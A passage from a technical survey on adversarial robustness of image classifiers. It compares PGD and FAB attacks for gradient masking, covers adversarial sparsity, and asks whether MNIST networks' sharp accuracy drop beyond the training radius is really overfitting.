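FAB ends with a short search along the line between the original image and the best point found, which reduces the distance a little further. It has no step size to tune, and one run gives the robust accuracy at every radius.

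On the released network, accuracy at radius 0.3 is 88.5% under FAB, slightly higher than under PGD. FAB finds adversarial examples at an average distance of 0.326, just outside the training radius, while DeepFool's average is 0.508. FAB is much weaker than PGD at 0.325, so the FAB curve alone would place the drop at slightly too large a radius.

Schott and colleagues also ran L∞ attacks that don't need the network's own gradients. Some estimated the gradient by changing one pixel at a time and measuring the effect on the output, and these left 89% to 90% accuracy at 0.3. Others built adversarial examples on a substitute network and scaled them until they fooled the target, and these left 92%. Across all L∞ attacks, the median distance to an adversarial example was 0.34, so accuracy falls from 88% at 0.3 to about 50% at 0.34. All these attacks fail on most images inside the training radius,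 so gradient masking is an unlikely explanation for the L∞ drop.

Exact verification would show whether the attacks miss adversarial examples. For ReLU networks, a solver can search the whole region and either find an adversarial example or prove that none exists. The problem is NP-hard and takes too much computation for large, normally trained networks, although Maini and colleagues note that mixed-integer programming has scaled to networks of reasonable size. Guarantees that take less computation can be very loose. For a different MNIST classifier, Schott and colleagues could guarantee an average L2 distance of only 0.69, while the median distance their attacks found was 2.3. For the released network at 0.3, the case against masking rests on the agreement between different attacks, which is strong evidence but not proof.

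### Where gradient masking does appear

On the same MNIST network, masking is severe when the attack uses a norm the network wasn't trained against. Schott and colleagues found a median distance of 4.8 with a gradient-based L2 attack, but 1.4 with their Boundary Attack, which uses only the predicted label. The results of PGD and FAB differ just as much. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent for 100 starts, on 500 test images.

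| L2 test radius | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 89.8 | 77.0 | 57.8 | 36.4 | 13.4 |
| FAB | 65.4 | 12.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Here, masking makes a steep fall look gradual. A researcher who used only PGD would conclude that the network trained in L∞ is also quite robust in L2. The gap between the attacks is similar in L1, where accuracy at radius 10 is 70.3% under PGD and 2.4% under FAB.

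PGD and FAB agree much better when the training and test norms match. At L2 radii of 2, 2.5 and 3, an MNIST network trained with L2 attacks has accuracies of 67.6%, 37.6% and 10.2% under PGD, and 67.8%, 39.2% and 11.0% under FAB. Masking is therefore unlikely to explain the weak L2 drop on MNIST in Ding and colleagues' results.

PGD can also fail for a numerical reason. The usual loss, cross-entropy, becomes almost flat when the score of the correct class is far above the others, and the limited precision of computer arithmetic can make its gradient exactly zero. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* gives an example for a CIFAR-10 defence that doesn't use adversarial training. PGD at radius 8/255 left 90.2% accuracy. Dividing all the class scores by a million, which can't change any label, reduced this to 12.9%, and a longer step reduced it to 2.5%.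 FAB reduced accuracy to 0.3% without any rescaling, because its steps don't depend on the scale of the scores.

For an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the choice of attack changes the height of the accuracy curve but not its general shape. At L∞ radii of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10/255, PGD leaves 65.5%, 49.0%, 36.6%, 29.6% and 22.4% accuracy, while FAB leaves 65.7%, 48.9%, 34.6%, 23.3% and 14.4%. PGD misses more adversarial examples as the radius grows, but neither curve has a sudden drop. DAA, the strongest attack on the MNIST network at 0.3, is very weak here and leaves 54.1% accuracy at 10/255.

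### What more compute does at a fixed radius

A network can also lose most of its measured accuracy at a fixed radius. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 42 image encoders, which are pretrained networks that turn an image into a list of features. They kept each encoder frozen and trained a linear classifier on its features for 100 ImageNet classes, then attacked 994 images at an L2 radius of 0.25, first with 10 PGD steps and then with 200, using five starts for each of two step sizes.

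Survival is the share of correctly classified images that, after the attack, still score higher for the correct class than for the class that scored second on the clean image. For ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, survival fell from 60.1% with 10 attack steps to 8.4% with 200. For DINO ViT-S/16, a smaller transformer pretrained without labels, it fell by only 2.0 percentage points. The 200-step attack took 41.03 GPU-hours for the whole set, and the 10-step attack took 2.15.

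Huang and colleagues asked whether the cheap attack contains a warning of this collapse. Their "margin" is a difference between two class scores, not the distance that the word has meant so far, so "score gap" is clearer here. For each image they record four numbers:

- M, the gap between the correct class and its closest rival on the clean image
- L, the largest fall in that gap within the radius that the gradient at the clean image predicts
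- D₁, the fall that a single gradient step of full length actually causes
- Dₖ, the largest fall found with k steps of PGD, counting the single step as a candidate

Dividing by L gives the three margin-drop coordinates:

$$\lambda = \frac{M}{L}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{L-D_1}{L}, \qquad \rho_k = \frac{D_k-D_1}{L}.$$

Slack (λ) is the size of the clean gap relative to the predicted fall. Shortfall (κ) is how far the single step falls short of the prediction. Drift (ρ) is what the longer attack gains beyond the single step. The gap that remains after the attack, again divided by L, is

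$$m_k = \lambda + \kappa - 1 - \rho_k = \frac{M-D_k}{L},$$

and the image survives exactly when this is positive.

For example, an image with M = 3, L = 2 and D₁ = 1.2 has a slack of 1.5 and a shortfall of 0.4. If 10 attack steps lower the gap by 2.0, the drift is 0.4 and the remaining value is 0.5, so the attack fails. If 200 steps lower it by 3.4, the drift is 1.1 and the remaining value is −0.2, so the attack succeeds. The slack and the shortfall don't change, because neither depends on the number of steps.

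An encoder's median drift under 10 steps predicts well how much survival it loses between 10 and 200 steps, with a rank correlation of +0.811. Survival under 10 steps has a correlation of −0.006 with the same loss, so a good score under the 10-step attack doesn't indicate whether it will last. Of the 11 encoders with the highest drift, all were among the 17 that lost at least 20 points, compared with only five of the 11 with the highest survival under 10 steps.

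This seems to happen because the loss surface curves away from the initial gradient. On 600 saved perturbations, drift had a correlation of 0.982 with the gain from moving at right angles to that gradient. A short attack has few steps in which to find such directions. Ten steps of size ε/10 cover at most ε, which is half the width of the region.

Huang and colleagues reran the attacks with 500 steps and got almost the same ranking, with a correlation of +0.996 between the two sets of losses. But survival for ViT-B/16 fell from 8.2% at 200 steps to 5.9% at 500, so 200 steps don't give the final value for every network.

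This experiment shows how badly a short attack can mislead, but it doesn't test the drop beyond a training radius. The 42 encoders had ordinary pretraining, so they had no training radius, and the main comparison kept the attack radius fixed. In a side experiment, drift at a smaller radius also predicted which encoders would lose more images at a larger one. Huang and colleagues also tested four robust encoders, and none of them lost any more images between 10 and 200 steps. But these encoders had far more slack than their ordinary counterparts, so their images were far from the boundary at a radius of 0.25. An adversarially trained network could behave differently when its images are close to the boundary.

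### Robustness that remains when accuracy is zero

Robust accuracy doesn't distinguish between an image with one adversarial example and an image with many. Olivier and Raj (2023), in *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, measure how hard adversarial examples are to find when they exist, and call this measure adversarial sparsity. For an L2 attack, they choose a random direction and allow only perturbations of length ε within a certain angle of it. They widen the angle until PGD finds an adversarial example, then average the required angle over 100 random directions. A larger average angle means adversarial examples are rarer.

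For L∞, the search starts at a random corner of the box, where every pixel value has changed by the full ε up or down. It then lets the attack reverse more and more of these changes, in a random order, until the attack succeeds. The sparsity is the average number of values the attack needs to control. If the successful corners were scattered at random, halving their number would raise the sparsity by about one.

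Olivier and Raj calculated sparsity only for images that have an adversarial example. At an L2 radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, an ordinary ResNet-18 had a sparsity of 0.180 radians (about 10 degrees), and an adversarially trained one had 0.553 (about 32 degrees). When they increased the radius until both networks had zero or near-zero accuracy, the adversarially trained network still had more than five times the sparsity of the ordinary one. Adversarial training can therefore still have an effect beyond the training radius, even when accuracy there is near zero.

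Their sparsity curve also has a local peak at the training radius of 0.5. On some images, training seems to have removed adversarial examples at exactly that distance but not at shorter ones. The peak is partly due to the definition of sparsity, which considers only perturbations of the full length ε, whereas robust accuracy also includes all shorter ones. It is still a sign that the training radius has an effect on CIFAR-10, although the accuracy curve has no sudden drop.

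Sparsity can also help to tell masking from partial protection. Olivier and Raj tested older defences that strong attacks reduce to 0% accuracy. JPEG compression of the input raised L∞ sparsity from 56.8 to 80.9, which suggests that it removes some adversarial examples, but it didn't raise L2 sparsity. However, the search inside each restricted region uses PGD, so masked gradients could also raise the sparsity by making the search fail. The comparison between adversarially trained and ordinary networks comes from CIFAR-10, so it doesn't show whether an MNIST network retains a similar advantage beyond 0.3.

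### Telling a radius effect from a compute effect

The most direct check is to vary the radius and the attack's compute separately on the same network. On the released MNIST network, increasing the number of PGD starts from 1 to 100 at radius 0.3 lowers accuracy by 3.7 points, while increasing the radius from 0.3 to 0.35 with 100 starts lowers it by 73.8. For ViT-B/16, increasing compute alone lowers accuracy by 51.7 points. As compute grows, accuracy should level off both at the training radius and beyond it. Going from 10 to 100 starts on MNIST lowers accuracy by 0.7 points at 0.3 but by 5.5 at 0.35. The attacks therefore probably overestimate accuracy more beyond the training radius, which makes the drop look too small.

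The attack's step size should be a fixed fraction of the radius so that results are comparable across radii, and an image misclassified under attack at one radius should count as misclassified at all larger ones. The evaluator should run several attacks, including at least one that uses neither PGD's loss nor the network's gradients, and record the smallest distance at which any of them fools the network on each image. A large gap between attacks, as in the L2 results for the MNIST network, means that the weaker attack's curve isn't usable. Another quick test is to divide the class scores by a positive constant, which shouldn't change accuracy under attack.

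Another check is to run the same attack on networks trained at different radii. At a test radius of 0.3, Ding and colleagues' MNIST networks trained at 0.2 and 0.4 differ by more than 85 points in robust accuracy. Both faced the same set of attacks, so a shortage of compute at that radius can't by itself explain the difference. Gradient masking could in principle explain it, because each network was trained against PGD up to its own radius. To rule that out, an evaluator would have to run FAB and a gradient-free attack on every network in the series, not only the one trained at 0.3.

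## What it means to overfit to a training radius

The drop on MNIST is real, as far as attacks can establish. Calling it "overfitting" implies that training fitted the network too closely to one radius and that a better network could have been trained. Researchers tend to make this claim only briefly, and they don't all mean the same thing by it. The word also has older meanings in work on adversarial training, and the remedies for those kinds of overfitting do not remove the drop.

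### Other effects with the same name

In the traditional sense, a model overfits when it has a low error on its training data and a high error on test data, because it has learned the noise in its sample. Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2024), in *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence*, add that people also use the word for performance lost through reusing a test set or through a shift in the data. *Does Order Matter* (2026) carries the traditional sense over to attacks. Its robust generalisation gap at radius ρ is the expected worst-case loss on new data minus the average worst-case loss on the training data:

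$$\mathrm{Gap}_\rho(f) = R_\rho(f) - \widehat{R}_\rho(f).$$

Both terms use the same radius. A common notation helps distinguish this from the other effects. For a network trained at radius ε, let A_train(r, t) and A_test(r, t) be its robust accuracy on training and test images at radius r after t epochs (passes through the data). Training ends at epoch T, and h is a small step in the radius.

| Effect | Accuracy lost | What varies |
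|---|---|---|
| Ordinary robust gap | A_train(ε, T) − A_test(ε, T) | the images |
| Robust overfitting | highest A_test(ε, t) over all t − A_test(ε, T) | the training time |
| Drop past the training radius | A_test(ε, T) − A_test(ε + h, T) | the test radius |

The ordinary gap between training and test accuracy can be very large on CIFAR-10. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes networks whose design limits how fast their output can change, trained for 3,000 epochs without data augmentation. One reached almost perfect certified accuracy on the training images even for perturbations of size 1, but the networks did much worse on test images at every perturbation size, so this gap is not tied to any particular radius.

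On MNIST, the ordinary gap between training and test accuracy is small. Ding and colleagues' network trained at radius 0.3 scores 91.76% on test images at that radius, so its accuracy on training images can be at most 8.24 points higher. On the same test images, its accuracy falls by 91.54 points when the radius increases from 0.3 to 0.4, so it generalises far worse to the larger radius than to new digits.

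Robust overfitting comes from training for too long. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained a CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 and attacked it throughout training with 10-step PGD at that radius. Its robust test error fell to 43.2% shortly after the first learning rate drop at epoch 100, then climbed to 51.4% by the end of training, while its robust error on training images kept falling. They found the same pattern on CIFAR-100, on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and on ImageNet, where further training of a publicly released network raised its robust error at 4/255 from 62.7% to 85.5%.

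Early stopping remedies robust overfitting. With 1,000 training images held out to choose the stopping point, a smaller CIFAR-10 network ended at 46.9% robust error, compared with 46.7% for the best version at any point in training. Neither weight penalties nor data augmentation alone did better. On MNIST, however, early stopping does not remove the drop in robustness beyond the training radius. The networks that Ding and colleagues selected using held-out images still collapsed there. CIFAR-10 shows the opposite pattern, with severe robust overfitting at 8/255 but no break in the robustness curve at that radius.

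A good score can also come from choosing a setting because it scores well. Rice and colleagues found that TRADES's published robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, which had seemed a clear advance over plain PGD training, depended on picking the version of the network that did best on the test set. In their own run, TRADES's robust error rose from 44.1% at its best to 50.6% at the end of training. A PGD-trained network selected the same way had a robust error of 42.3% under the same attack.

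The training radius can also be tuned, and its best value need not equal the test radius. *Subspace Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that, among radii from 8/255 to 20/255, training at 16/255 gave the best robustness against attacks of 8/255. That result is for a single-step method that confines weight updates to a small subspace. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) proves that guaranteeing robustness on test data generally requires a larger radius in training than in testing. Tuning the radius on test images inflates the score, so it is sound practice to use held-out images instead. Either way, the score is accuracy at 8/255, which doesn't show how the chosen network behaves under larger attacks.

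### Robust overfitting and the size of the radius

Robust overfitting depends on the training radius, which makes it easy to confuse with overfitting to the radius. Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, trained CIFAR-10 networks at L∞ radii from 0 to 10/255 and tested each at its training radius. Accuracy declined late in training only at the large radii. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, found the same pattern.

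The trend reverses beyond 8/255. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) compared the best and last versions of CIFAR-10 networks trained at three radii. The last column gives the drop in accuracy between the two versions as a fraction of the best accuracy.

| Training radius | Best robust accuracy | Last | Points lost | Share of best lost |
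|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 47.8% | 42.5% | 5.3 | 11% |
| 12/255 | 38.7% | 34.1% | 4.6 | 12% |
| 16/255 | 31.3% | 28.1% | 3.2 | 10% |

The accuracy loss shrinks in percentage points but hardly changes as a proportion, so much of the apparent improvement may come from having less accuracy to lose.

The three groups disagree about the cause. Dong, Xu and colleagues blame the labels, because training pushes the network towards full confidence in one class even for the worst perturbation of an image near a class boundary. A larger radius makes that target less reasonable for more images. Late in training the network memorises these hard images anyway. Largely the same images were hard for two separately trained networks, whose losses had a rank correlation of 0.85. Penalising the network for departing from the running average of its own earlier predictions cut the late drop in accuracy at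 8/255 from 7.72 points to 0.96.

Yu and colleagues got a result that is hard to reconcile with this. At a radius of 8/255, removing high-loss training examples left robust overfitting in place, while removing low-loss ones eliminated it. Wei and colleagues instead explain robust overfitting through features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. In their account, the network learns these features early and later forgets them because they also raise the score of the wrong class. At very large radii, it learns fewer of them and so has fewer to forget.

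These competing accounts all concern accuracy at one radius over the course of training. None predicts that accuracy will collapse just past that radius, and a network that had forgotten its shared features could still have a smooth robustness curve.

### What people mean by overfitting to the radius

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, write that adversarial training "overfits" (their quotation marks) to the threat model seen during training. A threat model specifies both a norm and a radius, so their usage covers both larger L∞ changes and changes in other norms. They argue that training requires confident, correct predictions inside the radius but imposes nothing outside it, so adversarial examples can lie immediately beyond it. This claim about where margins end up fits MNIST much better than CIFAR-10.

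Risse and colleagues call the bend in their curves only a possible sign of overfitting. They are concerned that if researchers measure success only by robust error at one threshold, a training method can succeed by moving the decision boundary until its distance from the data points is just above that threshold. The robust error is then low, but the network is hardly closer to ignoring small changes in general.

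Hou and Liu base the term on diagonal dominance and apply it to poor performance at radii both smaller and larger than the training radius. They include the drop in clean accuracy, which is 84.07% for a ResNet-18 trained at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 95.09% for one with ordinary training. But the loss at small radii comes with robustness, and a robustness curve can't show it without a second network for comparison.

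Durgule concludes from the Fashion-MNIST experiments that robustness does not transfer between radii. The results support this only for transfer from smaller to larger radii, since the network trained at 0.2 beats the one trained at 0.1 even when both are tested at 0.1.

### The argument in four premises

The claim that a network has overfitted to its training radius needs more than a steep curve. Spelled out, the argument runs:

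1. The robustness curve breaks at the training radius.
2. The break moves when the training radius changes.
3. A different training run could have kept much more accuracy beyond the radius, at little cost elsewhere.
4. The designer wanted robustness beyond the radius.

The first premise establishes that robustness drops. The second ties the drop to the training radius, since a drop at the same perturbation size regardless of the radius could come from the images themselves. The third shows that the drop is avoidable, and the fourth gives a reason to care about it.

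On MNIST, the measured curves support the first two premises well under L∞ attacks and only weakly under L2 attacks.

The premise that a larger training radius sacrifices little accuracy elsewhere also holds on MNIST, at least up to 0.3. Raising the training radius from 0.2 to 0.3 lifts accuracy at 0.3 from 0.84% to 91.76%, improves accuracy at 0.2, and lowers clean accuracy by only 0.26 points. Training at 0.4 instead of 0.3 gains 77 points at 0.4 but loses 5.3 points at 0.3 and 2.3 points of clean accuracy. Most people would still accept that tradeoff. Fashion-MNIST looks similar, with a gain of about 60 points at 0.2 and a loss of 1.6 points of clean accuracy.

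A curve of accuracy against perturbation size doesn't show how much robustness the designer wanted. Someone who wants a digit classifier to withstand changes of 0.30 would presumably also want it to withstand 0.35, since the extra change to each pixel is a twentieth of the brightness range. But if the hardware between the attacker and the classifier limits every change to 0.3, accuracy at 0.35 doesn't matter, and the argument that the network has overfit to its training radius fails for an MNIST network with exactly the same curve.

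The argument fails on CIFAR-10 because the accuracy curve has no break at the training radius, so there is no break to move. A larger training radius flattens the curve, lowering accuracy at small radii and raising it at large ones.

Gaining robustness at larger radii also lowers clean accuracy. In Ding and colleagues' networks, raising the training radius from 8/255 to 12/255 adds 5.5 points of robust accuracy at 12/255 but lowers clean accuracy by 7.3 points. *SORA* (2026) reports the drop in clean accuracy over a wider range of radii, for faster methods that craft each training example in a single step. As the training radius rises from 4/255 to 16/255, clean accuracy falls from 87.85% to 67.66% for its own method and from 87.40% to 61.20% for N-FGSM, an established alternative.

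Someone designing a CIFAR-10 network may well want robustness at 12/255, so the premise about the designer's wishes can be true while the first three premises are false. In that case, a network trained at 8/255 is specialised for attacks of about that size, and a user who expects larger ones should train a different network and accept its lower clean accuracy. "Overfitting" is a poor name for this specialisation because it suggests a mistake that better training would have avoided.

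### Overfitted or underspecified

The main objection to the term "overfitting" applies even to the MNIST networks. The training objective covers only changes up to 0.3, so a network that resists those changes and fails at 0.31 has met the objective. A designer who wanted robustness beyond 0.3 should have specified it. On this view the network is underspecified, meaning that the requirements leave its behaviour open in cases that turn out to matter. Calling this overfitting wrongly places the blame on the network, since it hasn't fitted noise.

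Roth and colleagues' definitions give the objection some support. The researchers distinguish a requirement, such as robustness, from a specification, the measurable quantity that stands in for it. Specification overfitting happens when improving one metric harms the main task or another metric. Underspecification is the failure to specify other properties the designer wants.

By that standard, robust accuracy at a radius of 0.4 is no evidence of specification overfitting on MNIST. Ding and colleagues' ordinary network scores 0.00% there and the one trained at 0.3 scores 0.22%, so adversarial training did no harm at that radius. It also lowered clean accuracy by only 0.25 points. The CIFAR-10 network in Hou and Liu's experiments fits the definition much better because it lost 11 points of clean accuracy, even though robustness on CIFAR-10 does not drop sharply beyond the training radius.

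The training radius stands in for "small changes", just as a training set stands in for all the images a classifier might meet. Risse and colleagues describe the threshold as a simplification of the idea that changes below it should almost certainly not alter the correct label. Nobody holds that changes of 0.3 are harmless and changes of 0.31 are not. A network that is robust only within the radius can therefore be overfitted even though it does exactly what its objective required, as a network that memorises its training set does.

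The analogy is good but not perfect. Training images are random draws from the population of interest, so statistical theory can predict how a network will do on new ones. The interval from 0 to 0.3 is not a random draw from the interval from 0 to 0.5, so predicting accuracy at 0.4 requires extrapolation, which resembles a shift in the data more than a new sample. The looser uses of "overfitting" that Roth and colleagues list include losses from such shifts, so the word isn't wrong here, though this use is far from its usual meaning.

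Overfitting and underspecification also suggest different remedies. Traditional overfitting calls for more data, regularisation or earlier stopping. Underspecification calls for a better specification, and on MNIST, training with a larger radius increases the radius at which robustness breaks down. The objection is therefore right about the remedy, but the reply is right that a designer who chose 0.3 as a rough stand-in has cause to complain about the result. It is fair to call an MNIST network overfitted to its radius if this means that training optimised for the exact value of a rough stand-in, but misleading if it implies that the usual remedies for overfitting will help.

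### A classifier whose margins all lie just above the radius

A classifier trained at radius 0.3 could have a margin of exactly 0.305 on every training and test image. Its robust accuracy would then be 100% at 0.30 and 0% at 0.31, with no gap between training and test data at the training radius. If its accuracy there also never declined during training, and nobody tuned anything on the test set, it is not overfitted in any of the older senses. Risse and colleagues have nearly this case in mind when they describe low robust error that does not serve the actual goals of robustness research.

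Whether the classifier is overfitted to the radius depends on whether larger margins were possible. Take two inputs of different classes that are 0.88 apart, the smallest L∞ distance Risse and colleagues found between MNIST images with different labels. On the line between them, the classifier gives the correct label within 0.305 of each input and a third label in the middle. Replacing the middle region with a single boundary halfway would raise both margins to 0.44 with no downside. The classifier's margins are only just large enough to meet its training target, and a designer who cared about robustness to small changes in general would be right to object.

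If the two inputs are 0.61 apart, a boundary halfway between them gives each a margin of 0.305. Moving the boundary away from one input brings it closer to the other, so no classifier can give both a larger margin, and the drop at 0.305 comes from the data. Stutz and colleagues consider a harsher case where two points of different classes are exactly one training radius apart. Adversarial training on worst-case examples then has to misclassify the rarer point, although a classifier that didn't need to resist attacks could label both correctly.

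The classifiers for the inputs 0.88 apart and 0.61 apart have identical robustness curves, but only the first is overfitted. A curve can therefore reveal a suspicious break, but it can't show whether the network could have done better. Attacks inside the training radius can't show this either. When Durgule attacked the two Fashion-MNIST networks at radius 0.1, their average losses after 20 steps differed by only 0.052, yet their accuracies at 0.2 are almost 60 points apart. Only comparison with the second network, trained at the larger radius, showed that the first one's collapse was avoidable.

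## What the training loss does to points inside and outside the radius

A robustness curve shows the final margins but not how training produced them. The training objective covers only the ball of radius ε around each image, so it can affect margins larger than ε only indirectly, through what the network learns inside the ball. One of the two main accounts of this effect tracks how the decision boundary moves as training updates the weights. The other attributes the effect to the high confidence that training requires all the way to the edge of the ball.

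### What a single update guarantees

Ding and colleagues analysed one training update on one example. Their loss is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class:

$$L(\delta,\theta) = \max_{j\neq y} f_j(x+\delta) - f_y(x+\delta).$$

It is negative where the network gives the correct label and zero on the decision boundary. For any loss level ρ, let

$$d_\theta(\rho) = \min\{\|\delta\| : L(\delta,\theta)\ge\rho\}$$

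be the distance from the image to the nearest point where the loss reaches ρ. The margin is then d_θ(0), and the distance grows as ρ rises.

Suppose an update changes the weights from θ₀ to θ₁ and lowers the worst loss in the ball:

$$\rho^* = \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\delta,\theta_0) \;>\; \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\delta,\theta_1).$$

Their Theorem 3.1 states that the distance to the old worst loss cannot shrink, so d_θ₁(ρ*) ≥ d_θ₀(ρ*). What this means for the margin depends on the radius:

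- If ε equals the margin, then ρ* = 0. The distance in the theorem is the margin itself, so the margin cannot shrink.
- If ε is smaller than the margin, then ρ* ≤ 0 and d_θ(ρ*) ≤ d_θ(0) both before and after the update. The update raises a lower bound on the margin.
- If ε is larger than the margin, then ρ* ≥ 0 and d_θ(ρ*) ≥ d_θ(0) both before and after. The update raises only an upper bound on the margin.

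Before the update, some point in the ball has a loss of ρ*. Afterwards none does, so the nearest point with that loss must lie further away than ε. An image with a margin above ε therefore still has a margin above ε after the update, but that margin may have shrunk almost to ε.

Ding and colleagues illustrate this with drawings of a one-dimensional input whose loss rises steadily as the input moves away from its original value. The invented numbers below do the same for a training radius of 0.3. Each update lowers the loss at 0.3 by 0.5, and before each update the input must move exactly 0.3 to reach the old worst loss.

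| Margin before | Loss before | Loss after | New distance to the old worst loss | Margin after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 10δ − 2 | 10δ − 2.5 | 0.350 | 0.250 |
| 0.20 | 10δ − 2 | 4δ − 0.7 | 0.425 | 0.175 |
| 0.40 | 10δ − 4 | 10δ − 4.5 | 0.350 | 0.450 |
| 0.40 | 10δ − 4 | 30δ − 10.5 | 0.317 | 0.350 |

When the margin starts at 0.20, the update can flatten the loss instead of shifting it, so the attacker's best result at 0.3 gets worse even though the boundary moves closer to the image. When the margin starts at 0.40, the update can steepen the loss, which makes the network more confident inside the ball but reduces the margin beyond it. In either case, the training loss at 0.3 doesn't show whether the update was helpful or harmful.

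In practice, adversarial training uses cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability p that the network gives to the correct class. Ding and colleagues relate cross-entropy to L through a smooth version of L. The gradient of cross-entropy is the gradient of this smooth loss multiplied by 1 − p, so the two gradients point in the same direction but differ in size. The lower-bound result therefore holds approximately for cross-entropy, as long as the radius doesn't exceed the margin measured with the smooth loss.

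The factor 1 − p also reduces the influence on the weights of images that the network already handles well. If p is 0.5 at the worst point in the ball, the factor is 0.5. If p is 0.99, the factor is 0.01, and the image has hardly any influence, whether its boundary is 0.31 or 0.45 away.

### Where the margins go on CIFAR-10

Ding and colleagues measured the margins of 500 random CIFAR-10 training images after every epoch. They compared a network trained at a fixed L2 radius of 2.5 with one trained by their max-margin method, which adapts the radius to each image. To estimate each margin, they ran 1,000 steps of an attack that searches for the smallest L2 change that causes a misclassification.

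At the start, most margins were close to zero in both networks, and training raised the average in both. But in the fixed-radius network, some margins stayed near zero while others grew past 2.5. After fixed-radius training, 37.8% of the images had margins below 0.05, compared with 20.4% after max-margin training. Ding and colleagues conclude that fixed-radius training "gives up" on hard images and keeps enlarging the margins of easy ones, as the theorem allows.

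Many of the images with margins near zero are probably misclassified even without an attack, since a misclassified image has zero margin by definition. The clean test error is 34.8% for the fixed-radius network and about 18% for the max-margin network, both close to the shares of near-zero images in the histograms. The histograms cover training images, so the overlap between near-zero and misclassified images is uncertain, but the harm from the large radius seems to be mostly lost clean accuracy.

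Margins on 1,000 test images show the same spreading across a series of networks. Ding and colleagues estimated these with a different minimum-distance attack.

| L2 training radius | Lower quartile of margins | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.76 | 1.21 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.91 | 1.62 |
| 1.5 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 1.87 |
| 2.0 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 2.03 |
| 2.5 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 2.10 |

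The margins spread out as the training radius grows. The upper quartile keeps rising and the lower quartile falls to zero, while the median barely changes after a radius of 1.0. A sudden drop in robustness would require the margins to cluster just above the training radius instead.

Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, measured the boundary's movement directly. They define its speed relative to an image as the rate at which the image's margin changes during training. If φ is the score of the correct class minus the best wrong score, and x̂ is the nearest boundary point, the speed is

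$$s = \frac{\nabla_\theta \phi(\hat{x})\cdot\theta'}{\|\nabla_x \phi(\hat{x})\|_q},$$

where θ′ is the direction in which training is moving the weights and q is 1 for L∞ attacks. The numerator is the rate at which training raises φ at the boundary point, and the denominator is how steeply φ changes with the input there. A flatter φ therefore makes the boundary move further for the same change in scores.

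Xu and colleagues ran one step of adversarial training at 8/255 on each of two partly trained networks, using a batch of CIFAR-10 images. The first network had been trained normally and had no robustness. The second had been adversarially trained and had 42% robust accuracy. The decision boundary was moving toward 28.8% of the correctly classified images with margins below 8/255 in the first network, and toward 29.4% of them in the second.

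This confirms that adversarial training can shrink the margins of vulnerable images, but the theorem may not fully explain why. It assumes that the update lowers the worst loss for the image whose margin shrinks. An update computed on a batch can raise that loss for some images while lowering it for others, which could also shrink their margins, and the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

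### Why this does not explain the sharp drop

The theorem applies equally to MNIST and CIFAR-10, so it can't by itself explain why their curves differ. But the share of images with margins above the training radius does differ, at about 92% for Ding and colleagues' MNIST network trained at 0.3 and about 46% for their CIFAR-10 network trained at 8/255. Most MNIST images, but fewer than half of the CIFAR-10 images, therefore reach the point where the loss provides little incentive to increase their margins further.

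That explains why the MNIST curve is still high at 0.3. It doesn't explain why nearly all the margins above 0.3 are below 0.4, because a lower bound just above 0.3 is compatible with a margin of 0.31 or 0.5. The theorem gives no guarantee beyond the radius, but that alone doesn't imply a sharp drop in robustness there.

The cliff also remains when training starts at radius zero and raises the radius slowly, which suggests that it does not come from starting with a radius larger than most margins. Ding and colleagues raised the radius linearly over the first 50 epochs. On CIFAR-10 at 24/255, this increased clean accuracy from 10.90% to 58.36%, as expected from their account of large radii. But the MNIST network trained this way up to 0.3 scores 90.09% at 0.3 and 0.00% at 0.4.

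### High confidence up to the edge of the ball

Stutz and colleagues focus on the confidence that adversarial training requires rather than the position of the decision boundary. The training target is 100% probability for the correct class, even for the worst image at the edge of the ball. They hypothesise that networks cannot extend such confident predictions sensibly beyond the ball, and that this is why adversarial examples often lie just outside it.

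Gradually blending an MNIST image of a 2 into one of a 7 illustrates this. The adversarially trained network stays highly confident throughout, even for blends that look like neither digit. Its label must change somewhere along the way, and ordinary adversarial training does not train it to become less certain first.

A rough calculation shows that high confidence at one distance gives little protection slightly beyond it. If the network is 99% confident at an L∞ distance of 0.3, the correct class leads every other class by a score of at least 4.6. To create an adversarial example at 0.35, an attacker must remove that lead by changing each pixel by up to a further 0.05. Across 784 pixels, this requires the lead to fall by an average of only about 0.12 per unit of brightness change in each pixel. A network can easily be that sensitive, so it can be 99% confident at 0.3 and still wrong at 0.35.

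CIFAR-10 is a problem for the hypothesis, as it is for the theorem, because the loss there is also lowest at full confidence, but accuracy does not drop sharply beyond the training radius. One possible explanation is that CIFAR-10 networks seldom reach full confidence, since more than half the images are already misclassified under attack at 8/255. Confidence would then cause a sharp drop only where training succeeds. This is plausible, but testing it would require comparing networks that differ only in their confidence at the training radius.

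### A target that fades with distance

Stutz and colleagues proposed confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT), which asks for less confidence as the perturbation grows. For an image with label y and K classes, the target distribution is

$$\tilde{y} = \lambda(\delta)\,\mathrm{onehot}(y) + \big(1-\lambda(\delta)\big)\frac{1}{K},\qquad \lambda(\delta) = \Big(1-\min\Big(1,\frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\varepsilon}\Big)\Big)^{\rho},$$

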